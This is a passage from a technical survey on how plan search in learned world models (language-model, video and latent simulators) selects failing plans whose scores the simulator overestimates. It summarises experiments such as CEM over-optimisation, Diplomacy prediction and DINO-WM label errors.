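To see the size of the effect, suppose a plan consists of ten numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its predicted score is their sum divided by √10, so that scores also have standard deviation 1. The best of 400 such plans scores about 3. Now suppose CEM keeps the top tenth of plans in each round, fits a separate normal distribution to each of the ten numbers, and resamples. With large pools, the centre of its distribution reaches a score of about 6.6 after four rounds. A single draw from the original distribution would score that high about once in 40 billion times. If the simulator starts to fail at a score of 5, best-of-400 will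 almost never find the failure, but CEM's distribution will be centred on plans that trigger it within four rounds.

How far CEM travels depends on the number of dimensions, the shape of the score and how much spread the planner keeps between rounds. If the plan is one number instead of ten, for example, the bell curve narrows so quickly that the search stalls at only about 3.

Gradient search uses the simulator's derivatives to find which small changes to the actions would most improve the predicted score, makes those changes, and repeats. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared it with CEM on a simulated maze task. They measured the gap between the simulator's predicted distance to the goal and the distance the plan actually achieved. This gap grew as gradient search went on, while CEM showed almost no gap.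 They suggest that gradient search moves smoothly into states absent from the training data, where prediction errors build up from step to step, and that it may also settle in misleading local minima.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, also found that longer CEM searches did no harm on a maze task with the same type of simulator. On several other tasks, though, longer searches turned good plans into failing ones, so CEM is not safe in general.

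Kwa and colleagues give an extreme example of how far a search can move from ordinary text. They used a gradient-guided search to find strings of words and symbols that a reward model would score highly. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model, so random sampling would need around 10^582 attempts to produce it. It scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's normal answers, so the search did not find a huge overestimate even though it had entirely left the range of sampled text.

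Distance from the original model's proposals is a poor measure of harm when comparing different kinds of search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes best-of-n as searching very locally around the original model, while reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and moves much further from it in KL divergence. In its experiments, reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the true score and to start lowering it. Some of that extra divergence may have little to do with the reward.

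### Common proposals that the simulator does not know

All of these distances are measured from the proposal distribution, but the simulator's errors depend on its training data. A plan can be common among the proposals and still have no support in that data. If half of the proposals are of a kind the simulator has never seen, Np exceeds 1 with three or more candidates, and the limit offers no protection.

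Candidate plans can easily fall outside the simulator's training data when the proposals and the simulator come from different sources. Agrawal and colleagues describe simulators trained on expert demonstrations, but their gradient planner starts from random actions, so its first guess may look nothing like expert behaviour even before the search begins. A language model can likewise keep suggesting a sensible plan that is missing from the recordings used to train the simulator. The simulator is more prone to error on such a plan, even though a person would find it ordinary.

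Yu and colleagues' penalty relies on the language model's answers being similar to the reward model's training data. They trained their measure of familiarity on those answers, as a stand-in for the training data, and assumed that the reward model is accurate on typical answers. Their results suggest that this assumption was good enough for the problems they tested. If typical answers were unlike the reward model's training data, the penalty would still treat them as safe.

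A plan can also be unfamiliar when each of its actions is familiar. In one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm moves a cube, and only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data. The planner went on to lose 16% of the problems it had solved, and limiting every action to the training range left that share unchanged. The failing plans combined individually normal movements into sequences that the simulator mispredicted.

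## Why language-model simulators can approve plans that fail

A language model's training text mentions almost any action that a person would propose in a kitchen or on a web page, so the wording of such a plan is usually familiar, even if the situation is not. Tutorials, manuals and stories mostly record actions that worked. For example, someone who writes "I took the mug from the table" was at a table with a mug on it. The training text can therefore have few examples of an impossible action failing, even when its wording is common, and a model that continues the text in the usual way will predict success.

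This account is hard to test directly, because developers rarely publish their training text. Simulators with known training data give it some indirect support. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs, including any error message. They report that a simulator trained only on successful runs is least accurate on buggy programs, so they kept failed runs in the training data. About 59% of their training programs crashed or ran out of time, which is probably a much higher share of failures than ordinary text contains.

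### Missed preconditions

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures of this kind in text games. The simulator is a language model that receives each proposed action along with the five most similar past actions and their outcomes.

The first case comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household, where the agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart. The agent proposed taking soap bottle 2 from the garbage can. The simulator predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." The five past actions included a successful pickup of the other soap bottle from a shelf and a visit to the garbage can, where bottle 2 was listed among the contents. A pickup was therefore a reasonable prediction, but some condition for taking the bottle at that moment, which Zhang and colleagues do not name,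 was not met.

The second case comes from ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory. The command was to connect the anode of a green light bulb to the cathode of a switch with a yellow wire. The simulator predicted a working connection, but the environment rejected the command because it matched no known action. The failure came from how the game parses commands, not from the circuit. Past failures help the simulator only when they show the kind of failure that is about to occur. Here, the game had rejected three of the five past actions for not naming specific contact points. The new command did name them, so if anything the examples suggested that it would work.

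How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) collected 1,590 decision points in ALFWorld. Each had four candidate actions, including one the agent could not carry out in its current state, such as taking an object from a place it had already left. Three language models predicted what the environment would show after each candidate. The prompt listed "Nothing happens." as a possible reply.

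| Simulator | Impossible actions predicted to work | After a precondition check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27% | 3% |

The precondition check required the model to first state in one sentence whether the conditions for the action held. This made the smallest model predict failure too often, including for a quarter of the actions that would have worked.

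Even a modest rate of missed failures matters when the agent compares many plans. Suppose one candidate in ten is an impossible shortcut that would get the top score if it worked. If the simulator misses 27% of these failures, independently for each candidate, the agent picks an impossible plan in 42% of pools of 20 candidates, compared with 6% if the simulator misses 3%.

### Other people's moves

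A feasible plan can also fail because of what somebody else does. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets to capture supply centres. The players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A rules engine can compute the next board from any set of orders, so researchers can check predictions even about orders that nobody gave. Game records alone don't allow this. Ni and colleagues replayed 33,279 recorded human games in the engine and kept the 99.7% that it reproduced exactly.

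Each simulator predicted the next board under two conditions, first with every player's orders and then with only the agent's own. The table gives the percentage of boards that each simulator predicted without a mistake. Orders interact most during movement phases.

| Simulator | All orders | Own orders only | All orders, movement | Own orders only, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
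| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 examples | 59.7 | 20.1 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 examples | 65.1 | 20.8 | 30.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 320,000 examples | 88.4 | 25.4 | 77.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 320,000 examples | 93.8 | 24.4 | 87.7 | 1.9 |

When given every player's orders, a fine-tuned model came close to learning the rules of the game. Without the other players' orders, it scored 1.9% in movement phases, even with sixteen times as much data and a larger model. That matches a trivial rule that carries out the agent's own orders and leaves everyone else in place. Showing the simulator earlier rounds made little difference. Asking the 8B model to predict the other players' orders before predicting the board raised its overall score only from 20.8% to 22.9%.

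Ni and colleagues then changed the agent's orders and kept everyone else's fixed. Some changes make no difference to the next board, for instance when both the old and the new move fail. The two Qwen simulators trained on 20,000 examples predicted a different board in 51.5% (1.7B) and 59.6% (8B) of these cases when given only the agent's orders. The rates fell to 33.1% and 29.4% when the simulators were given all orders. The higher rates probably arise because the simulator fills in different opponents' moves for different candidates, even though the other players could not have reacted to the agent's secret orders.

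The prompted GPT-6 models, by contrast, had spurious change rates of 40.4% and 45.9% with only the agent's orders, and 83.3% and 89.7% with everyone's. Some of this change is random variation. When Ni and colleagues repeated identical prompts at the setting meant to remove randomness, GPT-6-Sol gave consistent answers in only 3 of 17 groups and GPT-6-Luna in 2. The fine-tuned models were consistent in all 17.

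To test how this affects planning, Ni and colleagues had DipNet, a network trained to imitate human players, play both the agent and its six opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. It succeeded in 65.0% of games played directly in the engine. In the simulators that received only the agent's own orders, it succeeded in 82.8% of games with either Qwen model and 83.6% with GPT-6-Sol. The same orders succeeded in between 39.8% and 42.2% of games when replayed in the engine.

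Some of the shortfall from 65.0% comes from the replay, since the agent could not adapt its orders to the real board. When the Qwen simulators were given every player's orders, the replayed plans also fell short, with a success rate of about 51%. But those simulators had predicted about 56%, so they overestimated success by only 5 points, compared with more than 40 without the other players' orders. The agent did not choose among candidates in this test, so selection cannot explain the overestimates.

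A further experiment added selection. In each movement phase, DipNet proposed several sets of orders, the simulator predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set with the most predicted supply centres. The simulator was Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples. When its input included only the agent's orders, the predicted gain of the chosen set grew as the number of candidates rose to 32, but the realized gain did not. When the input also included the opponents' orders, choosing among ten candidates with the simulator worked nearly as well as choosing with the engine, so the lack of those orders explains most of the failure.

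The problem is smaller where the agent's own action largely determines the outcome. Ni and colleagues also predicted price moves on Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. Knowing the other traders' orders raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about 22 percentage points when the agent did nothing, but by about one point when the agent placed a large order.

### Unavoidable uncertainty and systematic error

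No simulator can know secret orders, so some of these errors are unavoidable. The prediction has two parts:

P(next board | own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | own orders) × P(next board | all orders),

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do, and every probability also depends on the game so far. The fine-tuned models learn the second factor well. The first is hard for any predictor. DipNet, which learned from far more human games, predicted 45.9% of the other players' individual orders correctly, more than any of the language models. But a single wrong order can spoil the whole board, and boards computed from its predictions were exactly right in only 0.1% of movement phases. Over all phases they were right 24.7% of the time, about the same as the best language models in the table. A single guess may not be able to do much better than that.

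However, unavoidable uncertainty does not by itself cause overestimates. If a simulator scored each plan by its average value over everything the opponents might do, weighted by the correct probabilities given what the agent knows, its scores would be the kind of Bayesian estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend. Ignorance would lower the value of the best available plan, but the highest-scoring plan would still be worth its score on average.

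The overestimates must therefore come from how the simulators handle the uncertainty. They predict one board for each candidate plan instead of averaging over many possible boards. If the opponents' moves they predict also differ between candidates, the agent will tend to choose the plan that happened to get the most favorable moves. For this reason, Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a distribution of the other players' actions.

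Most of this error is repeatable. The Qwen simulators always give the same board for the same input, and the DipNet opponents in the planning tests also follow a fixed policy. Some of the error is probably shared across the simulators, because all four overestimated success when they saw only the agent's orders, even though they come from two model families and two had no training on the game records. Sampling many sets of opponents' moves could turn part of the repeatable error into rollout noise, which averaging would reduce, but only if the sampled opponents played like the real ones.

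### Errors that build up over steps

When a plan has several steps, the simulator has to base each prediction on its earlier ones. If it wrongly predicts that the agent picks up the soap bottle, it may go on to predict that the agent puts the bottle in the cart, and the scorer then receives a prediction in which the task is complete.

Ni and colleagues measured how prediction errors build up over five steps of Diplomacy when the simulator is given every player's orders. The Qwen3-8B simulator trained on 20,000 examples predicted the fifth board exactly in 68.8% of games when it started from the true fourth board, and in 13.2% when it started from its own prediction of that board. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 57.2% and 0.2%. On Polymarket, the fine-tuned models predicted the direction of a 24-hour price move more accurately with a single prediction than by chaining 24 hourly ones, even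 though the chained version received fresh trading data every hour.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in longer predictions on web and desktop tasks. Three language models picked the true next state over a similar-looking wrong one in 77% to 86% of cases. But when the models wrote out full plans, another language model judged that only 50% to 65% of them agreed with the steps in a tutorial for the task. Mei and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead WebDreamer, the web agent described earlier, imagined each candidate's consequences. WebDreamer's success rate rose until it was looking about two steps ahead, then levelled off or fell.

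### A scorer with the same blind spots

In WebDreamer, the same language model predicts the outcome and grades it. A grader could detect that a predicted success is impossible, but it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the simulator.

In an example from Chen and Chen, an agent using Llama-3.1-8B was standing at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. One of its options was to go to that same garbage can, which does nothing. The simulator described the agent arriving and finding the CD, and the option's score rose from 6.82 to 7.47 on a scale of 1 to 9, overtaking the correct action of picking up the CD. With the environment's true reply, the score fell to 5.04.

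Without any simulation, the scorer in the two larger models already gave the impossible action the lowest score in about 60% of all decisions. The simulations predicted the failure more than 80% of the time in those decisions, but only 62% of the time in the rest, where a warning would have been most useful. The simulations were therefore more likely to miss a failure when the scorer had missed it too, though they still caught most of the failures the scorer missed.

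The overlap canceled the benefit. Adding a model's own simulations changed the share of correct choices by between −1.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Adding the true next observations raised it by 8.1 to 11.0 points, so the scorers evidently use accurate outcomes when they have them.

A different simulator helps if it has knowledge the scorer lacks. Simulations written by Qwen3.8-27B raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points. The same simulations did not help Gemma-4-31B, which recognises impossible actions about as well as Qwen does. Llama's optimistic simulations made both larger models less accurate.

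A plan can also fail because the agent misuses accurate predictions, so a failure does not prove that the simulator was wrong. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Most agents did somewhat worse on average with the copy than without it, though the GPT-5 family was the exception. Many agents rarely used the copy, and when they did, they often misread the results or failed to act on them.

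### Why repeated samples agree

Running the same simulation several times does not correct a repeatable error, because all the samples come from the same weights and prompt. If the model assigns a 95% probability to a successful pickup, about 95% of its samples will describe one, whether or not the agent can reach the bottle. Ten samples will all describe a success about 60% of the time, and the agent may mistake that agreement for evidence that the prediction is right.

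Zhang and colleagues' confidence figures suggest how strongly samples can agree, although they did not measure agreement itself. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token, or piece of a word, in its prediction. In ALFWorld, mean confidence was 0.99, while the predictions' overlap with the true observations averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 0.98 and 0.61. A 20-token prediction with an average token probability of 0.99 has a total probability of about 82%, so roughly four out of five fresh samples would repeat it word for word. Agreement on the outcome could be even higher, because samples with different wording can describe the same outcome.

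Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of predictions, the more confident one was more accurate in 66% of pairs in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement may likewise help an agent rank predictions without showing how likely each one is to be true.

### Where language-model simulation works

Fine-tuning on the right records can make these simulators much more accurate. Ko and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs and their outputs. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models that they prompted without fine-tuning. The new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs. On three tasks left out of training, the match rate fell sharply to 53.3%, though it was still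 higher than that of the prompted models.

Best-of-N selection with this simulator also seemed to help. An agent that wrote four programs at each step and ran only the one with the best predicted score reached an average leaderboard percentile of 50.2, compared with 45.4 for an agent without the simulator. The standard error of the difference was 3.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance. A rule that added a bonus for uncertain predictions gained 6.7 points, with a standard error of 2.5. Under both rules, the agent ran the chosen program before building on it and submitted the program with the best measured validation score. A program that the simulator overrated therefore wasted time but was unlikely to become the final answer.

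Retrieval can supply knowledge that the model lacks. When Mei and colleagues gave their models the relevant tutorial, the share of plans that agreed with it rose from 50–65% to 85–95%. Some of that rise is expected, because the plans were graded against the same tutorial. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better on a set of real desktop tasks, succeeding 38.5% of the time with simulation based on retrieved tutorials, compared with 31.2% with WebDreamer's method and 28.5% without simulation. The tutorials also let the agent benefit from looking about three steps ahead instead of two.

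Better predictions do not always lead to much better choices. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma-4-26B a memory of past actions and rules drawn from past mistakes, which raised its share of exactly correct predictions from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. Some of that gain came from learning how each game phrases its replies. With one type of agent, adding this simulator raised task success only from 23.9% to 26.1% in ALFWorld and from 44.4% to 52.2% in ScienceWorld. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, success rose in two of four settings and fell in the other two. A wrong prediction does harm only if it changes what the agent does and the agent cannot recover. Predictions changed Gemma's action in only 5% to 17% of the steps where it saw one.

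Simulation can help even when most of its predictions are wrong. Chen and Chen's agent, using Qwen3.8-27B, solved 81.3% of full ALFWorld games when it scored actions alone and 90.3% when it first imagined their outcomes, about the same as when it saw the true outcomes (88.8%). Yet when it went to a place because the simulation predicted the target object would be there, the object was there only 32% of the time. The agent still solved 87.3% of games when it got reminders of what it had last seen at each place instead of simulations, so much of the benefit came from putting relevant memories next to each option.

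## Why video and latent simulators can reward odd plans

The recordings used to train a robot simulator cover far fewer actions than a language model's training text, because most recordings show a person steering the robot through a task until it succeeds. The simulator also receives each plan as numbers, such as a gripper position for every tenth of a second, and a planner can easily sample sequences unlike any in the recordings.

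### From a plan to a score

When the simulator is a video model, a scorer turns the generated frames into a number. The scorer can be a separate network, as in the Push-T example, or a vision-language model that receives the frames and a description of the task. Some video models also predict the plan's value themselves.

The scorer can make its own mistakes. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows three generated videos in which the scene hardly changed. GPT-4o, acting as the scorer, rated two as complete successes and the third as a near success.

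A latent model skips the frames. An encoder network compresses the current image into a list of numbers, called features, and a predictor computes how the features should change after each action. The planner then compares the last predicted features, ẑ(a), with the features E(g) of an image g that shows the goal:

predicted cost(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − E(g)‖².

The plan with the lowest predicted cost has the highest predicted score. One goal image is enough to define a task, so nobody has to write a reward function.

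The distance between features can be small even when the robot is not close to success. Zhang and Li (2026) separated this problem from errors in the predictor in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* They executed all 64 candidates from the last round of short CEM searches and measured how much worse the top-scoring candidate was than the best one. They divided this loss by the loss from a random pick, so 0 means a perfect choice and 1 means one no better than random.

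For JEPA-WM, a released latent model, the loss was 0.61 on PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze. Zhang and Li then removed the predictor from the calculation by scoring each plan on the image it actually led to, and the loss fell to 0.06. On Push-T the same change lowered it only from 0.58 to 0.53. The predictor therefore caused most of the error on PointMaze, but on Push-T most of it came from the distance, so a perfect predictor would barely improve the choice of plan there.

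The distance can also mislead on familiar actions. On a task where a robot arm reaches around a wall, Zhang and Li had JEPA-WM score action sequences taken from the released dataset. The model's top choice lost about twice as much as a random pick. In 26% of the episodes, at least one recorded sequence succeeded, but the top choice never did.

### Weak response to the action

A video model can generate a convincing scene while making little use of the planned action. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe such a model as a product of two factors:

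P(video | scene, action) ∝ P_prior(video | scene) × P_residual(video | scene, action).

The prior describes what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual describes what the action changes. In an invented example, the prior favours success by 20 to 1, but the planned grip is so loose that the residual favours failure by 5 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 4 to 1 in favour of success, so the robot still succeeds in 80% of rollouts.

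*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can leave the residual weak. If every scene in the training data comes with only one action, a model can predict the recorded outcomes from the scenes alone, so the training objective doesn't require it to learn what a different action would have done.

To test this on actions with known outcomes, they altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper overshoot or let go early, and ran the results in a physics simulator. On one set of tabletop tasks, 484 altered runs failed and 1,196 still succeeded. Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts both images and values, gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the failures and about 70% of the successes. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher value 49.7% of the time.

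A simulator that responds weakly to the action can also be pessimistic. On a set of longer tasks, the same model gave values above 0.5 to only 9 of 359 failures and 1 of 331 successes. Its predictions were low for nearly every plan and did not separate good plans from bad ones.

A simulator that responds weakly to actions does not automatically favour odd plans either. If it ignored actions, every candidate would get the same score, and odd plans would win only in proportion to their share of the pool. They win more often if the simulator registers a plan's advantages but not its risks. For example, a hurried grab brings the object to its target sooner than a careful one, so it will score higher if the simulator shows a firm grip whatever the gripper does.

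A simulator can also overestimate failing plans and still rank them below good ones. Xu and colleagues tested a video model on a physical robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. Each test paired an action sequence that worked with one that failed from the same start. For the failing sequences, the predicted ending was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure in 13 of 15 cases, and in all 15 cases of a second test. Yet the sequence that worked had the more success-like prediction in 80% and 93% of the pairs. An agent choosing within these pairs would usually have chosen correctly, even though the simulator showed nearly every failure as something like a success. (The agent could not use this particular score, because computing it requires recordings of both outcomes.)

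Yang and colleagues applied similar alterations to 12 model configurations and measured how often the generated video still showed the failure that the altered action should cause. The rate ranged from 13% to 49% for models that take numerical actions and from 31% to 87% for models that take a written instruction.

More training on successful runs did not help DreamDojo, a robot video model, show failures correctly. Further training on one robot's data raised the smaller version's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it showed correctly fell from 49% to 23%. Part of that fall may be because the original model rarely showed a completed task under any action. The larger version correctly showed 13% of failures both before and after the extra training.

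These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat, because Yang and colleagues assumed the altered actions would fail and did not execute them. When Xu and colleagues executed the same types of alterations, 71% of the runs still succeeded. The robots and the sizes of the alterations differed, so this percentage does not apply directly, but some of the predicted successes that *MiraBench* counts as errors may have been correct.

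### Motion that does not match the command

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested a more basic requirement, that the generated arm goes where the action sends it. They executed 1,750 action sequences from 50 two-armed tasks in a physics simulator and had six video models generate a video for each. All six models had learned the tasks from expert demonstrations. A separate network then estimated the grippers' positions from the videos. Its estimates were off by about 3 millimetres on average when it was tested on the physics simulator's own videos.

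Some of the sequences were demonstrations. The others were demonstrations replayed from a different starting state, slightly altered demonstrations, actions from a learned policy, and movements sampled from the robot's feasible range. On these less familiar sequences, the error in the grippers' path was 10 to 35 millimetres larger than on demonstrations, depending on the model (rotation errors were converted to an equivalent distance). The share of videos with visible defects, such as a blurred or missing arm, rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points. A judge looking for defects would therefore have accepted most videos, whether or not the motion was right.

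An error in the arm's path can make a plan look better or worse than it is. Even a one-centimetre error can determine whether a gripper closes on an object or beside it. When Chen and colleagues trained the same six models on a wider range of actions, the path error fell for all of them.

### Predicted and real success rates

Developers also use video models to estimate how often a robot policy will succeed before they try it on a robot. These estimates show where the overestimates fall. *DreamTrue* (2026) had people judge generated videos of 240 action sequences from four policies and compared their judgements with a physics simulator. For its baseline video model, the results across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty followed the line

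predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087.

On this line, a policy that never succeeds has a predicted success rate of about 9%, while a policy that succeeds 90% of the time has one of 91%. The overestimates were largest for the worst policies, where the model showed the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this an interaction hallucination and reports that adding failed interactions to the training data makes it less common.

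Video models can also respond too weakly to changes in the scene. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeded less often in the second, for example because an object had moved. They then ran the same policies inside seven video models. On two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change. A plan that works only when a basket is in its usual place may therefore keep its high score after somebody moves the basket.

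Other results are much better. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a video model on a robot's unsupervised play and found a correlation of 0.877 between predicted and real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) included failures in its training data, compared six policies over 90 real sessions each, and found a correlation of 0.983.

Such correlations show that a video model can separate good policies from bad ones. They are weaker evidence that it can choose a good plan. A success rate averages over many runs, so a false success on one run can cancel a false failure on another. A planner also searches for actions that score highly in the video model, which these policies did not do.

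### A pull toward familiar outcomes

Some of the wrong predictions resemble what a robot would normally do in the scene. In one example that Chen and colleagues picked to illustrate errors, the task was to put a pair of shoes in a box. The commanded movements kept the grippers at the sides of the box, but one video model showed them moving toward it. In another example, a different model showed the grippers approaching a bread basket that they should have stayed away from.

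*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of drift in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. Dreamer's simulator, a recurrent state space model, summarises the situation in a latent state and updates it after every action. Each new image corrects this state while the agent is acting, but an imagined run has no new images, so every predicted state depends on the one before.

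Berger and colleagues trained agents on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run, with five training runs per task. They also trained five networks to predict the next latent state and used how much the networks disagreed to find familiar and unfamiliar starting states. From each starting state, they simulated 50 steps in latent space, decoded the body's position, and compared it with the position a physics engine produced from the same actions.

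In the runs from unfamiliar states, ensemble disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level of the familiar runs, even though the gap between imagined and true positions kept growing. The imagined runs had apparently drifted back to latent states that the training data covered well, where the networks make similar predictions, while the real body was somewhere else. An agent that relied on disagreement would therefore have received no warning late in these runs. In a comparison model that works with body positions instead of images, predictions became unstable but disagreement stayed high.

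The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the growing gap. It comes from two-dimensional plots of latent states in the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding.

They measured the effect on reward with 5,000 imagined runs per task and type of simulator, using 1,000 random starts from each of the five training runs. At every step, they calculated the predicted reward minus the physics engine's reward for the same actions. The predictions were accurate when images corrected the latent state at each step, but systematically too high without images.

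Berger and colleagues suggest that the well-covered states tend to come from high-performing behaviour. This is plausible because the agents collected their own training data as they improved, so much of it probably shows competent movement. If the best-covered states had low rewards, the same drift would produce underestimates.

Drift may not account for the whole gap, since at least two other causes may contribute. Dreamer's policy learns by seeking high rewards in imagined runs, so training has already favored actions whose rewards the model overestimates. The physics engine also replayed a fixed list of actions, so the real body could not correct a stumble that the imagined run did not contain. The gap is still the right measure of the overestimate for a plan that the agent executes without feedback.

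A simple formula shows when such a pull favours odd plans. Let a typical recorded outcome be worth 0.8, and let the simulator mix it with the truth:

predicted score = (1 − w) × executed value + w × 0.8.

If the pull has the same strength, w, for every plan, the scores move closer together but keep their order. The order can change if the pull is stronger for odd plans. For example, an ordinary plan worth 0.7 with w = 0.1 scores 0.71, while an odd plan worth 0.1 with w = 0.9 scores 0.73 and ranks higher.

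However, this kind of pull cannot lift a bad plan above 0.8, so the odd plan loses if the pool contains an ordinary plan that scores 0.9. The danger is greatest when the typical recorded outcome is also the best possible one, as in a collection of successful demonstrations. A failing plan can then score almost as high as any working plan in the pool, and a little noise or a coarse grading scale can make it win.

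A simulator biased toward familiar scenes can also leave obstacles out of its predictions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, trained DINO-WM, another latent model, on 500 recorded runs of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They then added objects that were not in the recordings, such as a teapot and a parcel. In the predicted images, these objects warped or vanished within a few steps. In one prediction, an obstacle disappeared from the robot's path, and the vision-language model judging the predictions chose an unsafe plan. In another case, DINO-WM predicted that the robot would pick up a green pepper, but the attempt failed.

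The candidate plans came from a policy trained on demonstrations in the same kitchen, so the scene was unfamiliar here, but the movements were not. The new objects also made predictions about familiar ones less accurate. When the researchers painted the new objects out of the input image, the accuracy of the predicted appearance of everything else rose from 0.63 to 0.79 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

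### Wrong dynamics learned from wrong labels

A simulator can also learn a wrong rule from its data. Tian and colleagues traced one such case while studying why longer searches sometimes produce worse plans. In their Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach the place shown in a goal image. Tian and colleagues planned using CEM with the released version of DINO-WM. CEM sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations, and they executed its current plan after every iteration.

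The share of the 148 problems that the plan solved rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling throughout. By the 30th iteration, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of simulator, task and planner. Besides CEM, they used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the sampled plans, giving more weight to those that score better. LeWM is a third latent model, whose encoder and predictor are trained together.

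| Simulator | Task | Planner | Problems solved at some iteration | Share lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 14% |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 8% |
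| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 7% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. A few losses would occur even if the planner exploited no errors, because a plan near the threshold for success can pass at one iteration and narrowly miss at a later one. Each problem has 30 chances to count as solved but only one to stay solved. CEM on Cube, where an arm moves a cube, lost 16% of the problems it had solved, but its overall success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. The fall on Wall is far too large to be explained this way.

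Tian and colleagues also measured how much of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. On Wall, this share averaged 85% at iteration 10 and 44% at iteration 20. It plays the same role as the reliability λ in the normal model, except that λ stays constant however many plans the agent compares. The share falls because the search keeps moving to candidates on which the simulator is less accurate.

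Checks for unusual predictions did not identify the failing plans. A check scores 1 if it ranks every failing plan as more suspicious than every working one, and guessing scores 0.5. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56 and 0.63. These checks examine the predicted outcome, which looks normal because the planner has searched for plans whose predicted outcome matches the goal. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted final states as close to the training data as a real image would be.

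The cause on Wall was a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored position labels it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so its predicted position changes by half as much as it should. For example, ten units of action move the agent twenty units, but the predicted position changes by ten.

This error also occurs on ordinary plans, but it grows with the size of the action. A movement of half a unit produces a position error of half a unit, and a movement of five units produces an error of five. Tian and colleagues found that the failing plans exploited this error by using actions that were too large. The search could enlarge an error the simulator had learned from its training examples, so it didn't need a region without data to find a large one. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar effect for terms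 that are small in ordinary cases.

Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped only partly, raising final success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52. The wrong rule also holds inside that range. Correcting the labels and training DINO-WM further raised success to 0.82 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. On a smaller set of 50 problems, the same extra training with the original labels reached only 0.42, compared with 0.84 with corrected ones, so the labels made the difference and not the additional training. (A penalty on plans whose actions do not fit their predicted movements reached 0.76 on the full set without new labels.)

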